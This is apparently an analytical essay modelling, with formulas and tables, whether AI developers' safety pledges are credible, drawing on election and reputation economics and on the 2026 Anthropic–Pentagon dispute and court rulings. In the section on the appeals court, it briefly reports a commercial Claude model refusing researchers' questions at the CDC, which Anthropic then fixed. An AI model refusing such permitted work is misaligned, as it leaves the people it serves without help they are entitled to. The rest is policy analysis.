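| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0 |

Demanding more can help or hurt voters, as two elections at δ = 0.7 show. If L's ideal point is 0.1 from the median voter's and R's is 0.9 away, ordinary voters get a policy 0.1 away, because R cannot credibly promise anything closer than 0.13. Demanding voters push L to 0.03. If both ideal points are 0.5 away, competition between the candidates gives ordinary voters exactly what they want, but demanding voters get a policy 0.43 away. On average, the losses exceed the gains at every δ above 1/2, so the median voter would do better not to make this demand.

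### A demand that does not shrink the promise

The result depends on voters demanding the full move from every candidate with a clean record, whatever his rival's record. If they instead demand this only while both candidates have clean records, then once either has broken a promise, the other only has to match him, as in the original model.

Voters then get the extra concession without reducing the largest credible promise, which stays at 0.77 at δ = 0.7. The average distance from the median voter falls to 0.004.

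This works because the policy always lies between the two ideal points, so the candidates' losses always add up to the distance between those points. When the winner moves further toward the voters, his loss equals his rival's gain. Each candidate wins half the time, so over many elections he gains as much from his rival's concessions as he loses from his own. His expected payoff with a clean record therefore remains −1/2 per election. His payoff after a breach is also unchanged, because the extra demand lapses as soon as anyone is disgraced. The value of his reputation is the difference between these two payoffs, so it stays the same.

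If voters always demand the full move, this balance breaks down in two ways. A clean candidate who faces a disgraced rival makes extra concessions and gets none in return. The disgraced candidate still benefits from those concessions, which makes disgrace a weaker punishment.

Aragonès and colleagues were therefore right that asking for more can reduce the value of a reputation, but whether it does depends on when the audience asks. If policies far from candidates' own preferences hurt them disproportionately, the milder rule should even increase the value of a reputation, because each concession then helps the loser more than it hurts the winner.

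The drawback of the milder rule is that voters must ask less of the remaining clean candidate just after his rival has been caught breaking a promise. While one candidate is in disgrace, the average policy is 0.33 from the median voter, which is no better than if nobody could make credible promises. No candidate breaks a promise in the basic model, but some will outside it. If one AI developer abandoned a pledge on dangerous models, the public would have to accept less caution from the others, when it would probably want more.

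### Which developers gain from a rival's caution

The milder rule preserves the value of a reputation only because losing candidates still care what the winner does. So the same rule would work on AI developers only if a developer benefits when its rivals have to be more careful.

Each candidate benefits when the other makes a concession, because it moves the other closer to their own position. Developers' preferred positions probably all lie on the same side of the public's, so a rival's extra caution has to help them in some other way. It could help a developer whose leaders seriously fear an accident at a competitor. They would share in the harm, so they would value the competitor's safeguards for much the same reason as the public.

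A developer that cares only about money can also benefit from a rival's extra caution, if that caution takes time. When a competitor spends four more weeks testing a model, everyone else gains four weeks on it. If an audience demands four more weeks of testing from every developer, each one loses ground when its own launch is delayed and regains it when its rivals' launches are delayed. The demand therefore hurts each developer less than it appears to, as long as no important competitor escapes it.

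A demand that costs money but no time is different. A profit-seeking developer gains very little when a rival has to pay for outside auditors or reserve expensive hardware for safety tests. The developer still bears its own costs in full, so every addition to the demand reduces the value of its reputation. For such a developer, the milder rule does not avoid this trade-off, which also appears in the prices customers pay.

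It is hard to tell from a developer's public statements which kind it is. Anthropic's argument for California's SB 53 is one that a company worried about its rivals' carelessness would make, but so could a company that already had the required safety practices and wanted its competitors to bear the same expense. A better test would be whether a developer helps make its rivals safer at its own expense and without gaining a commercial advantage, for example by giving them its safety tools.

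### How high to set the standard

An older model is a closer match for developers that care only about their own margin. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, studied politicians who have no policy preferences but like being in office and dislike effort. Voters ignore promises and re-elect the incumbent if results are good enough. They can observe the results but not his effort, and the results also depend on conditions that only he can see before he decides how hard to work.

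A simple case shows how voters can ask too much. Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to the incumbent, each unit of effort leaves him worse off by 1, and results equal his effort multiplied by conditions, which are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If voters set a standard of K, he needs effort K divided by conditions to meet it. He makes that effort when conditions are at least K, which happens with probability 1 − K. Otherwise he does nothing. Voters therefore receive K(1 − K) on average. A standard of 0.5 gives them 0.25, a standard of 0.8 gives them 0.16, and a standard of 1 gives them nothing.

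In the election model, an incumbent who can't meet the standard has no reason to come close to it, so a demand that is even slightly too large doesn't get a partial response. Similarly, if a developer expects customers or regulators to condemn its next release whatever it does, the prospect of their disapproval gives it no reason to spend anything on further safeguards.

That example fixed the value of staying in office at 1, but the value depends on what voters will demand later. If voters raise the standard for a future term, they make office less attractive, which weakens the incumbent's reason to work in every earlier term. Ferejohn overlooked this effect and concluded that voters should set the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023) found the error in a comment with the same title as his paper, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. The best plan for voters is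 to start with a high standard and relax it.

Gieczewski and Li solve the case in which each unit of effort lowers the politician's payoff by one unit, conditions are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and a defeated politician never returns. The chance of re-election is 50 per cent in the first term, 62 per cent in the second and 66 per cent in the third, and approaches 68 per cent in later terms. If one term in office is worth 1 and δ is 0.9, their equations give a first standard of about 0.59, a second of 0.47, and later ones that settle near 0.40. Ferejohn's constant standard would be 0.52. Voters can demand more than that in the first term because the incumbent expects later terms to be easier.

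An audience could treat AI developers the same way, making its heaviest demands early and easing them for developers that comply. But this schedule suits a job that stays equally important from one term to the next. AI models are becoming more capable, so the audience would relax its demands as the possible harm grew. Developers might also doubt a regulator's promise of lighter scrutiny in three years, because it will be hard to keep if the models of that year can do far more damage.

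Ferejohn's model also suggests a gentler way for voters to get more from an incumbent. If they make his position more valuable, he has more to lose, so they can ask more of him. Ferejohn's proof relied on the constant standard, but Gieczewski and Li find that the result still holds under some assumptions. An audience that wants a larger pledge from an AI developer may therefore do better to increase the reward for a clean record than to only demand more.

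So far the audience has acted as one. In Ferejohn's model, voters lose their influence when each cares only about his own share of what the government provides. The incumbent needs only a majority, so he satisfies the voters who ask for least. Anyone left out has a reason to lower his demand and replace someone in the majority, who then has to lower his. This continues until nobody asks for anything. Voters can avoid this by judging the incumbent on total output, but they must first agree on how to measure it and then resist offers of special treatment.

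The result should be weaker for AI developers, who do not need a fixed majority of customers and sell much the same model to all of them. Still, a developer facing many separate safety demands can meet the easiest ones and lose a few customers over the rest, so an audience that wants more has to agree on what to ask for.

### How long to hold a breach against a developer

An audience also has to decide how long to punish a breach. People are rarely as unforgiving as the voters in the election model, and a developer planning to break a pledge will take that into account.

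Kumar calculates how much a limited punishment lowers the largest credible promise. This part of his draft does hold up, apart from a misprinted threshold. His voters here only require the winner to match his rival, so a good reputation is worth as much per election as in the original model. If voters disbelieve a candidate for two elections and then trust him again, he loses that value twice, and the condition for the largest credible promise becomes

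d = (δ + δ²) × (1 − (1 − d)³)/3.

At δ = 0.7, the limit falls from 0.77 to 0.17. The table applies the same equation to other lengths of punishment.

| Elections of disbelief after a breach | Largest credible promise at δ = 0.7 | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1 |
| All later elections | 0.77 | 1 |

If voters disbelieve a candidate for only one election after he breaks a promise, he cannot make any credible promise, however patient he is. His reputation is never worth as much in a single election as he could gain by breaking the largest promise it is meant to support. If the disbelief lasts two elections, even an almost perfectly patient candidate can credibly promise at most 0.63. If it is permanent, he can credibly promise anything once δ reaches 0.75.

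Short memories and large demands also make each other's effects worse. If voters always demand the full move from clean candidates, as in the corrected calculation, and forgive a breach after two elections, no promise is credible at any δ below 1. A public that demands a lot and forgets quickly may therefore get less from developers than one that asks for little and remembers breaches.

Distrust hurts the audience too, which tempts it to forgive. At δ = 0.7, the average policy is 0.05 from the median voter while both candidates have clean records and 0.33 while either is in disgrace. A single voter gains nothing by believing a disgraced candidate, who will govern at his ideal point as long as everyone else expects him to. But if all voters agreed to forget the breach, and the candidate expected them to go on trusting him, the distance could return to 0.05 at once. Voters therefore have a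 good reason to forgive after each breach, and a candidate who foresees this has little reason to keep his promise.

Ferejohn points out that voters cannot bind themselves to a choice that will look unattractive when they have to make it. He also found that they have less control over politicians who can return to office more easily after a defeat. Gieczewski and Li show that this finding, like the one about the value of office, holds only under certain assumptions. Duggan and Martinelli's (2017) survey of this literature, *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, treats commitment as a problem for voters as well as politicians, and concludes that repeated elections reduce it for both. Voters who expect to need their threat again have some reason to carry it out now.

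An audience that needs the product is under more pressure to forgive than these voters are. Voters get a government whether or not they believe politicians' promises, and by disbelieving they lose only the better policies that credible promises would have brought. A customer comes closest to this position by continuing to use a developer's model while ignoring the developer's safety pledges, for example by refusing to pay extra for them. This punishment does fairly little harm to the customer, who could keep it up for years.

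Some customers do not have this option. A hospital that may use a model only if it can rely on the developer's assurances must either trust the developer or do without the model. If its staff have spent a year building their work around that model, every month of distrust disrupts that work, and the hospital will look for a reason to trust the developer again. The developer can easily offer one, such as an apology, a new safety officer or a revised policy. A government that depends on the same model may be in a similar position. How long the developer thinks its customers can manage without the model then matters more than how angry they are on the day of the breach.

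There are also good reasons to forgive a developer, which may miss a commitment through bad luck or only seem to miss one because outsiders misread what happened. In *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, Ramos (2023) describes work with Avidit Acharya and Elliot Lipnowski on politicians who expect some bad results that are not their fault. If voters judge them on the latest result alone, staying in office becomes less attractive, and they may put in less effort than if voters considered a longer record. *Optimal Political Career Dynamics* derives a graded form of accountability, in which good results improve a politician's chances of re-election and bad results reduce them. Newcomers are among the hardest-working politicians and the most vulnerable to defeat. After years of good results, a politician has enough goodwill to survive a failure.

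Such a scheme fits commitments that a developer can miss by accident and put right later, such as publishing a risk report on time. A longer punishment would support a larger promise, but the audience would lose more after every accident. It should therefore choose the shortest punishment that supports the promise it wants. In the election model at δ = 0.7, three elections of disbelief are enough to support a promise of 0.4, and a fourth would only prolong the audience's loss.

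Accumulated goodwill is more dangerous when a developer has promised to withhold a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. A developer with a long record of punctual reports could expect the most forgiveness, and might therefore break the promise even though a single breach could be catastrophic.

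## What customers can demand, and what they must leave the developer

Customers can reward a trustworthy developer by paying it more as well as by choosing it, whereas voters can reward a trustworthy politician only by electing him. The extra payment gives the developer something to lose, so a customer who negotiates a lower price may lose the safety that came with the higher one. Economists worked this out for ordinary firms whose customers cannot check a product's quality before buying it.

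### Why an honest seller needs a margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider firms whose promises no court can enforce and whose managers place no value on honesty. Before buying, customers can tell only whether a product falls below some minimum quality. After buying, they learn its true quality and immediately tell one another, so a firm that cheats one customer loses everyone who would have paid for high quality.

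Even this is not enough to keep the firm honest. If competition has driven the price down to the cost of making the good product, an honest firm earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. But it can make a one-time profit by selling the inferior product at the same price. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so nobody makes the good product, even though customers would gladly have paid what it cost to make.

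The remedy is a price above cost, which gives the firm a margin on every honest sale. The firm keeps its promise as long as its future margins are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler describe the margin as "protection money" that customers pay the firm. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also finds that high-quality products must sell at a premium, and adds that the premium repays sellers for building a reputation.

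A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative, because a firm that cheats collects that price too and can sell large quantities of inferior goods. Klein and Leffler show that some price will still keep the firm honest unless cheating would let it increase its sales enormously. At an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, the increase would have to exceed 20 times its honest sales. With δ at 0.8, which corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent, an increase of more than four times its honest sales could be enough that no price would keep it honest. An AI developer might come closer to such an increase than a maker of washing machines, because another copy of a model costs almost nothing, although the developer still needs hardware to run it.

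In Klein and Leffler's model, rivals can't undercut a firm that earns such a margin, because customers know that a firm charging less would have too little to lose and would cheat. Firms instead compete for the margin by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending absorbs the excess profit and serves as collateral. By the same reasoning, a data centre that a developer could rent to others is poor collateral for its promises. The months its engineers spent adapting a model to one hospital's records are better collateral, because the developer cannot sell that work to anyone else.

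### How much safety a price can support

In a simple model, a developer sells to its customers at a price p per period, net of all costs except safety. The safety work it has promised costs s per period. If it skips this work, customers find out at the end of the period, and from then on it earns only u, its fallback payoff.

A developer that keeps its promise earns p − s in every period. If it breaks the promise, it saves s once and then loses p − s − u in each later period. Later periods together count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, so the developer keeps its promise if

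s ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (p − s − u),

which simplifies to

s ≤ δ(p − u).

The table applies this formula with δ = 0.8.

| Price p | Fallback payoff u | Most costly safety promise the developer will keep | Margin left after paying for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the top row, the developer would save 8 by breaking its promise, but it would lose its margin of 2 in every later period. That margin is also worth 8, because later periods together count four times as much as the present. If customers demanded s = 10, the whole price would go to safety, so the developer would have no margin to lose and would keep none of its promise.

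Customers with bargaining power can use it to get more safety or a lower price, but they have to give up some of one to get more of the other. If they push the price from 10 to 8, they save 2 but reduce the largest credible safety promise by 1.6. If they then insist on the old standard of 8, the developer may well sign, but it will do better by skipping the safety work.

The same arithmetic shows when an offer is too cheap to believe. If u is 0, a developer must charge at least 7 to be trusted to keep a promise that costs 5.6. A rival that offers the same promise for 6.5 can be trusted to spend only 5.2. To make this comparison, customers need to know roughly what the safety work costs, and they usually don't. Klein and Leffler suggest that they look at how much the seller has visibly sunk into its brand name, because a firm could recover that money only by charging more than its costs.

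The margin also need not be excess profit because, as Shapiro argues, it can repay what a developer invested in building its reputation. Suppose a newcomer has to spend 8 on safety for one period before anyone will pay for that safety. If it then earns a margin of 2 in every later period, it recovers exactly what it invested. If customers regard that margin as waste and bargain it away, the next newcomer has no reason to build a good name.

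### Developers that customers cannot replace

The fallback payoff, u, matters as much as the price. Suppose a hospital would pay 10 for a model whose safety promises it believes. If another developer's model is just as good, the hospital can leave after a breach, so u is 0 and the developer will keep a promise that costs up to 8. If no other model can do the work, the hospital has to stay. It might then pay 7 for the same model without the promises, which raises u to 7, and the developer will only keep a promise that costs up to 2.4.

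If customers cannot replace a developer, p − u therefore shrinks to the amount they will pay for safety itself, which is 3 here. After a breach, they can withhold only what they were paying for the broken promise. That is probably less than the promise is worth to society, because a hospital has little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

More competition is not always better, though. A rival that could take over after a breach lowers u, but the hospital can also use that rival to push p down before any breach. A hospital that wants safety should keep a second supplier ready, for example by writing its software so that it can switch models within weeks, but should not use that supplier to push the first one's price as low as possible. This will be hard for a purchasing department that is judged on savings.

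### What a large buyer can put in a contract

Klein and Leffler leave the courts out of their model, but a large buyer can negotiate terms that courts can enforce. It can require a supplier to pass certain tests before bidding and reserve the right to inspect the supplier's safety work later. In a warranty, the supplier promises that the product meets a stated standard. An indemnity requires the supplier to cover the customer's losses if something goes wrong, and a termination clause lets the customer leave early without paying for the rest of the contract.

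Termination clauses work by lowering u, since a customer who has to pay until the end of a three-year contract cannot punish a breach in its first year. Warranties and indemnities make the breach itself expensive. If a breach obliges the developer to pay F at once, the condition for keeping the promise becomes

s ≤ δ(p − u) + (1 − δ)F.

With p = 10, u = 3 and δ = 0.8, making the developer pay 7 in compensation for a breach raises the limit on safety spending from 5.6 to 7. A larger payment wouldn't raise it further, because a developer that had to spend more than 7 on safety would earn less than its fallback payoff and would prefer to withdraw the promise openly. The customer can instead use the compensation to get a lower price. If a breach costs the developer 5.6 in compensation, the customer can get the original 5.6 of safety for 8.6 instead of 10.

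An enforceable penalty therefore lets customers press for low prices and safety together, which reputation alone does not. In a review of how people enforce incomplete contracts, MacLeod concludes that threatening to stop buying is generally not the most efficient method. Paying for measured performance or improving the law can often achieve more. But the customer has to prove the breach to a judge, and a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized" would be hard to litigate. Klein and Leffler note that enforcement costs can be substantial even where quality is easier to measure, so the seller's wish for repeat business may still be the cheapest way to ensure that it keeps its promise.

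Indemnities are also limited because a developer can't pay out more than it owns. A buyer can require the developer to carry insurance, which makes victims more likely to receive something. But if the insurer bears the loss instead of the developer, F shrinks. Insurance makes a safety promise more credible only if the insurer inspects the safeguards itself or charges careless developers more.

A customer that inspects a product before buying avoids some of these problems, since it can reject a bad one without proving anything in court. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) found that buyers purchase in one of two ways. Some invite many suppliers to bid, place large orders and inspect what arrives. Others place small orders with a few long-standing suppliers and inspect little. A government with its own test laboratories can buy AI models in the first way. The hospital cannot run such tests, so it will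 usually have to buy in the second way and rely on the margin it pays to give the developer a reason to maintain quality.

The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, shows how much a large buyer can check. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to support top-secret projects. Each time Anthropic supplies a new Claude model, the department and the cloud companies that host it run their own security tests and evaluations before approving it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

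Contracts for AI models can also restrict the customer. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI said in a July 2026 statement that its contracts with the Pentagon contain similar wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a clause allowing "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and lists bans on mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions.

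A developer that limits use only by contract has to trust the customer. Anthropic's limits on how the military used its models were purely contractual. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had deployed it, so its main protection was that the military wanted its next model.

### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Both sides had a valuable relationship to lose. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth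 ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic presented its position as a judgment about its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

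The department held that a supplier should not set limits beyond those in the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in either disputed use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that officers might have to call Anthropic during an operation to ask for an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) takes the department's side, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

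Anthropic wanted a credible promise that the military would not use Claude for two purposes, and the military wanted one that Claude would work when soldiers' lives depended on it. If the military had no interest in the disputed uses, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the near term. But it might have wanted to keep those uses available for later, or feared that other suppliers would ask for limits too.

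At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and every other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

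At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed in early March. On 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

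These penalties went far beyond the loss of a customer. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In the customer model, such a threat adds to the cost of keeping a promise. With p = 10, u = 3 and δ = 0.8, a promise that costs 2 per period is easy to keep. If a powerful customer threatens to take away another 4 per period unless the developer drops the promise, the cost rises to 6, which is above the limit of 5.6. A developer that cared only about profit would then drop the promise.

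Anthropic did not give in. Perhaps its leaders believed in the limits themselves, or feared that giving them up would alienate employees and other customers. They may also have expected the courts to strike down the worst of the penalties. The company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same weeks, so its refusal doesn't prove that it keeps every pledge whatever the consequences. Still, it kept a costly safety commitment against the wishes of a customer with exceptional powers to punish it.

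### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to sabotage by an "adversary". She stressed that the department was free to choose its suppliers and did not order it to buy anything from Anthropic.

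The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in the military's choice of technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

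Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm, only that Claude might prove unreliable in an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would breach its terms.

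Judge Lin had found less in the record. The refusals she described came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the department before the penalties that the company did not object. Judge Lin also thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, whereas the majority in Washington thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

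That difference matters to other developers that promise to limit how customers use their models. If the government may not punish criticism, a developer that defends its limits in public risks only the contract. But it also risks its sales to military contractors if the government may treat the limits themselves as a security risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

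Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument when they asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". This is probably too strong, since the department objected to limits on its own use, not to safeguards such as testing a model before release. But a developer deciding whether to promise such limits now has to weigh the chance of a similar penalty.

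### What the other customers did

The dispute might seem to test whether customers will pay for safety, since Anthropic had publicly refused a large customer on safety grounds and other customers could respond by buying more or less from it. Judge Lin's order describes some of their reactions. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what being associated with it might bring. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Many defence contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude, and Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from such customers.

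Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to stress the damage in court. It also shows little about what customers thought of the limits. Even a contractor that admired Anthropic's stand would have had to consider leaving, because Hegseth had threatened the contractor's own business with the military. Customers were responding to the government's penalty for keeping a promise, but p − u depends on how they would respond if the developer broke one.

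Investors' behaviour is no easier to interpret. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and that they closed 17 per cent higher on the first day. The exclusion evidently had not deterred investors, who may have admired the company's firmness, or may have looked at its growth and considered the Pentagon a small part of the business.

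A choice experiment would be a more direct measure of willingness to pay. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of offers that differ in price and safeguards, and infer from their choices how much more they would pay for a safeguard. However, respondents spend no real money and may want to look responsible. Contract renewals after a known breach would be better evidence, if researchers could separate the effect of the breach from the effects of price changes and the release of better models.

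The experiment would also need to distinguish between safeguards that protect the buyer and safeguards that protect other people, because paying a developer for fewer wrong diagnoses gives it no reason to keep a promise about biological weapons.

### Who could do without whom

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to them. The department could replace Claude, but it took more than six months. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which relays a CNBC report, states that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed.

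OpenAI was one of the alternatives, and its contracts contain bans that look much like the two the department had refused to accept from Anthropic. It is not clear from the published wording why the department accepted them from OpenAI. If it considered the banned uses illegal or already against its policy, it may have seen the bans as compatible with "any lawful use". It may also matter who decides what counts as a banned use. OpenAI describes its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", while the department accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. In a memo to employees that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

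Anthropic's most capable cyber model, Mythos, was harder to replace. Judge Lin noted that the government kept discussing the use of Mythos with the company it had called a security threat, and she cited news reports from April 2026 that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to public-sector security teams through a government cloud. Anthropic requires these customers to pass its verification programme first. Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, although Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

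In late November, Anthropic was still excluded from military contracts, while Judge Lin's order still blocked the wider ban. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). When asked on television on 20 November whether Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, Michael said it definitely was.

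## Whether a broken pledge is noticed and punished

In the customer model, customers always found out at the end of the period if safety work had been skipped. Few AI pledges are that easy to check. Outsiders cannot see how carefully a developer tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, or how well it guards the model's weights.

### A chance of getting away with it

Suppose that customers notice a breach with probability q and otherwise go on trusting the developer. Skipping the work still saves s at once, but it now costs the developer its later margins of p − s − u only with probability q. The developer keeps its promise if

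s ≤ qδ/(1 − δ) × (p − s − u),

which simplifies to

s ≤ qδ(p − u)/(1 − δ + qδ).

At q = 1 this is the earlier limit, δ(p − u). The table uses p = 10 and δ = 0.8.

| Chance that customers notice a breach, q | Most costly promise kept, u = 0 | Most costly promise kept, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The limit at first falls more slowly than the chance of detection, q. If q drops from 1 to 0.25, a developer with u = 0 will still keep a promise of 5, because a smaller promise leaves it a larger margin and therefore more to lose if customers notice a breach. The fall is much steeper when q is low. Raising q from 0.02 to 0.1 adds 2.1 to the limit, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 1.3. An audience that can make only one inspection should therefore look at something nobody checks, such as the security of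 model weights, before rechecking something outsiders can already partly see.

Late discovery also lowers the limit. If customers always find out, but only at the end of the fourth period, the developer can skip the work until then, and the limit is δ⁴(p − u), or 4.1.

Customers may also blame a developer that has kept its word. Let f be the chance, in each period, that they mistake an honest developer for one that broke its promise, and stop trusting it for good. The limit becomes

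s ≤ δ(q − f)(p − u)/(1 − δ + qδ).

With q at 0.25, a false-alarm rate f of 0.1 lowers the limit from 5 to 3. If the press is as likely to accuse an honest developer as a dishonest one, q equals f and no promise is credible, however loud the accusations are.

### Auditors, incident reports and whistleblowers

An outside auditor can raise q for conduct that customers never see, and a competent one can also lower f by clearing developers of false charges. Much depends on who chooses the auditor. In California's market for vehicle emission inspections, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found car owners 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms with higher overall failure rates also lost business. A developer that picks its own auditor gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient, and an auditor that passes everybody adds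 nothing to q. Customers or a regulator could choose the auditor instead.

Incident reports reveal a breach only if it causes an incident. They work tolerably for safeguards against common failures, but a safeguard against a rare disaster could be missing for years without anything going wrong. If its absence produces a visible incident in one period out of fifty, q is 0.02, and incident reports alone support a promise of only 0.7. Reports of near misses would raise that figure, but for the worst dangers somebody has to inspect the safeguard itself.

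Employees often know about a breach long before any incident. Suppose 200 of them know, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. Then q is 0.18 and the limit is 4.2. If protection from dismissal raises each person's chance to one in a hundred, q rises to 0.87 and the limit to 7.8. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because they share the same managers, may all own stock in the company, and may each wait for somebody else to speak. The developer can also tell fewer people. If only ten know, the limit falls back to 2.8 even with the protection. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted may therefore help detection as much as its anonymous reporting channel does.

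### How a good record wears away

So far q has not depended on what customers think of the developer. But the more people trust a developer, the more they tend to excuse bad signs. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) works out the consequences.

As in Mailath and Samuelson's example of the firm and its customers, a patient firm benefits because customers think it might be a kind that always works hard. Here, though, customers do not see its effort, only a good or bad public sign, and hard work makes a good sign more likely. A firm whose customers trust it earns 2 in a round if it works hard and 3 if it slacks. A patient firm can still expect to average nearly 2 over the whole relationship, but Cripps and colleagues prove that the benefit of customers' uncertainty is temporary. If the firm is in fact an ordinary profit-seeker, customers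 will almost surely find out eventually.

If the ordinary firm always worked hard, customers would expect the same results from both kinds of firm. They could not use a bad sign to work out which kind they had, so they would not react to it. But then the firm would have no reason to work hard. It must therefore slack some of the time, and over the years the bad signs add up.

The temptation to neglect a pledge grows as a developer's reputation improves. Suppose a bad sign is three times as likely from a developer that neglects its pledges as from one that keeps them. After one bad sign, customers who thought it 50 per cent likely that the developer was reliable lower their estimate to 25 per cent, while those who were 99.9 per cent sure lower theirs only to 99.7 per cent. A single lapse therefore does little harm to a developer with an excellent reputation, so it allows itself another.

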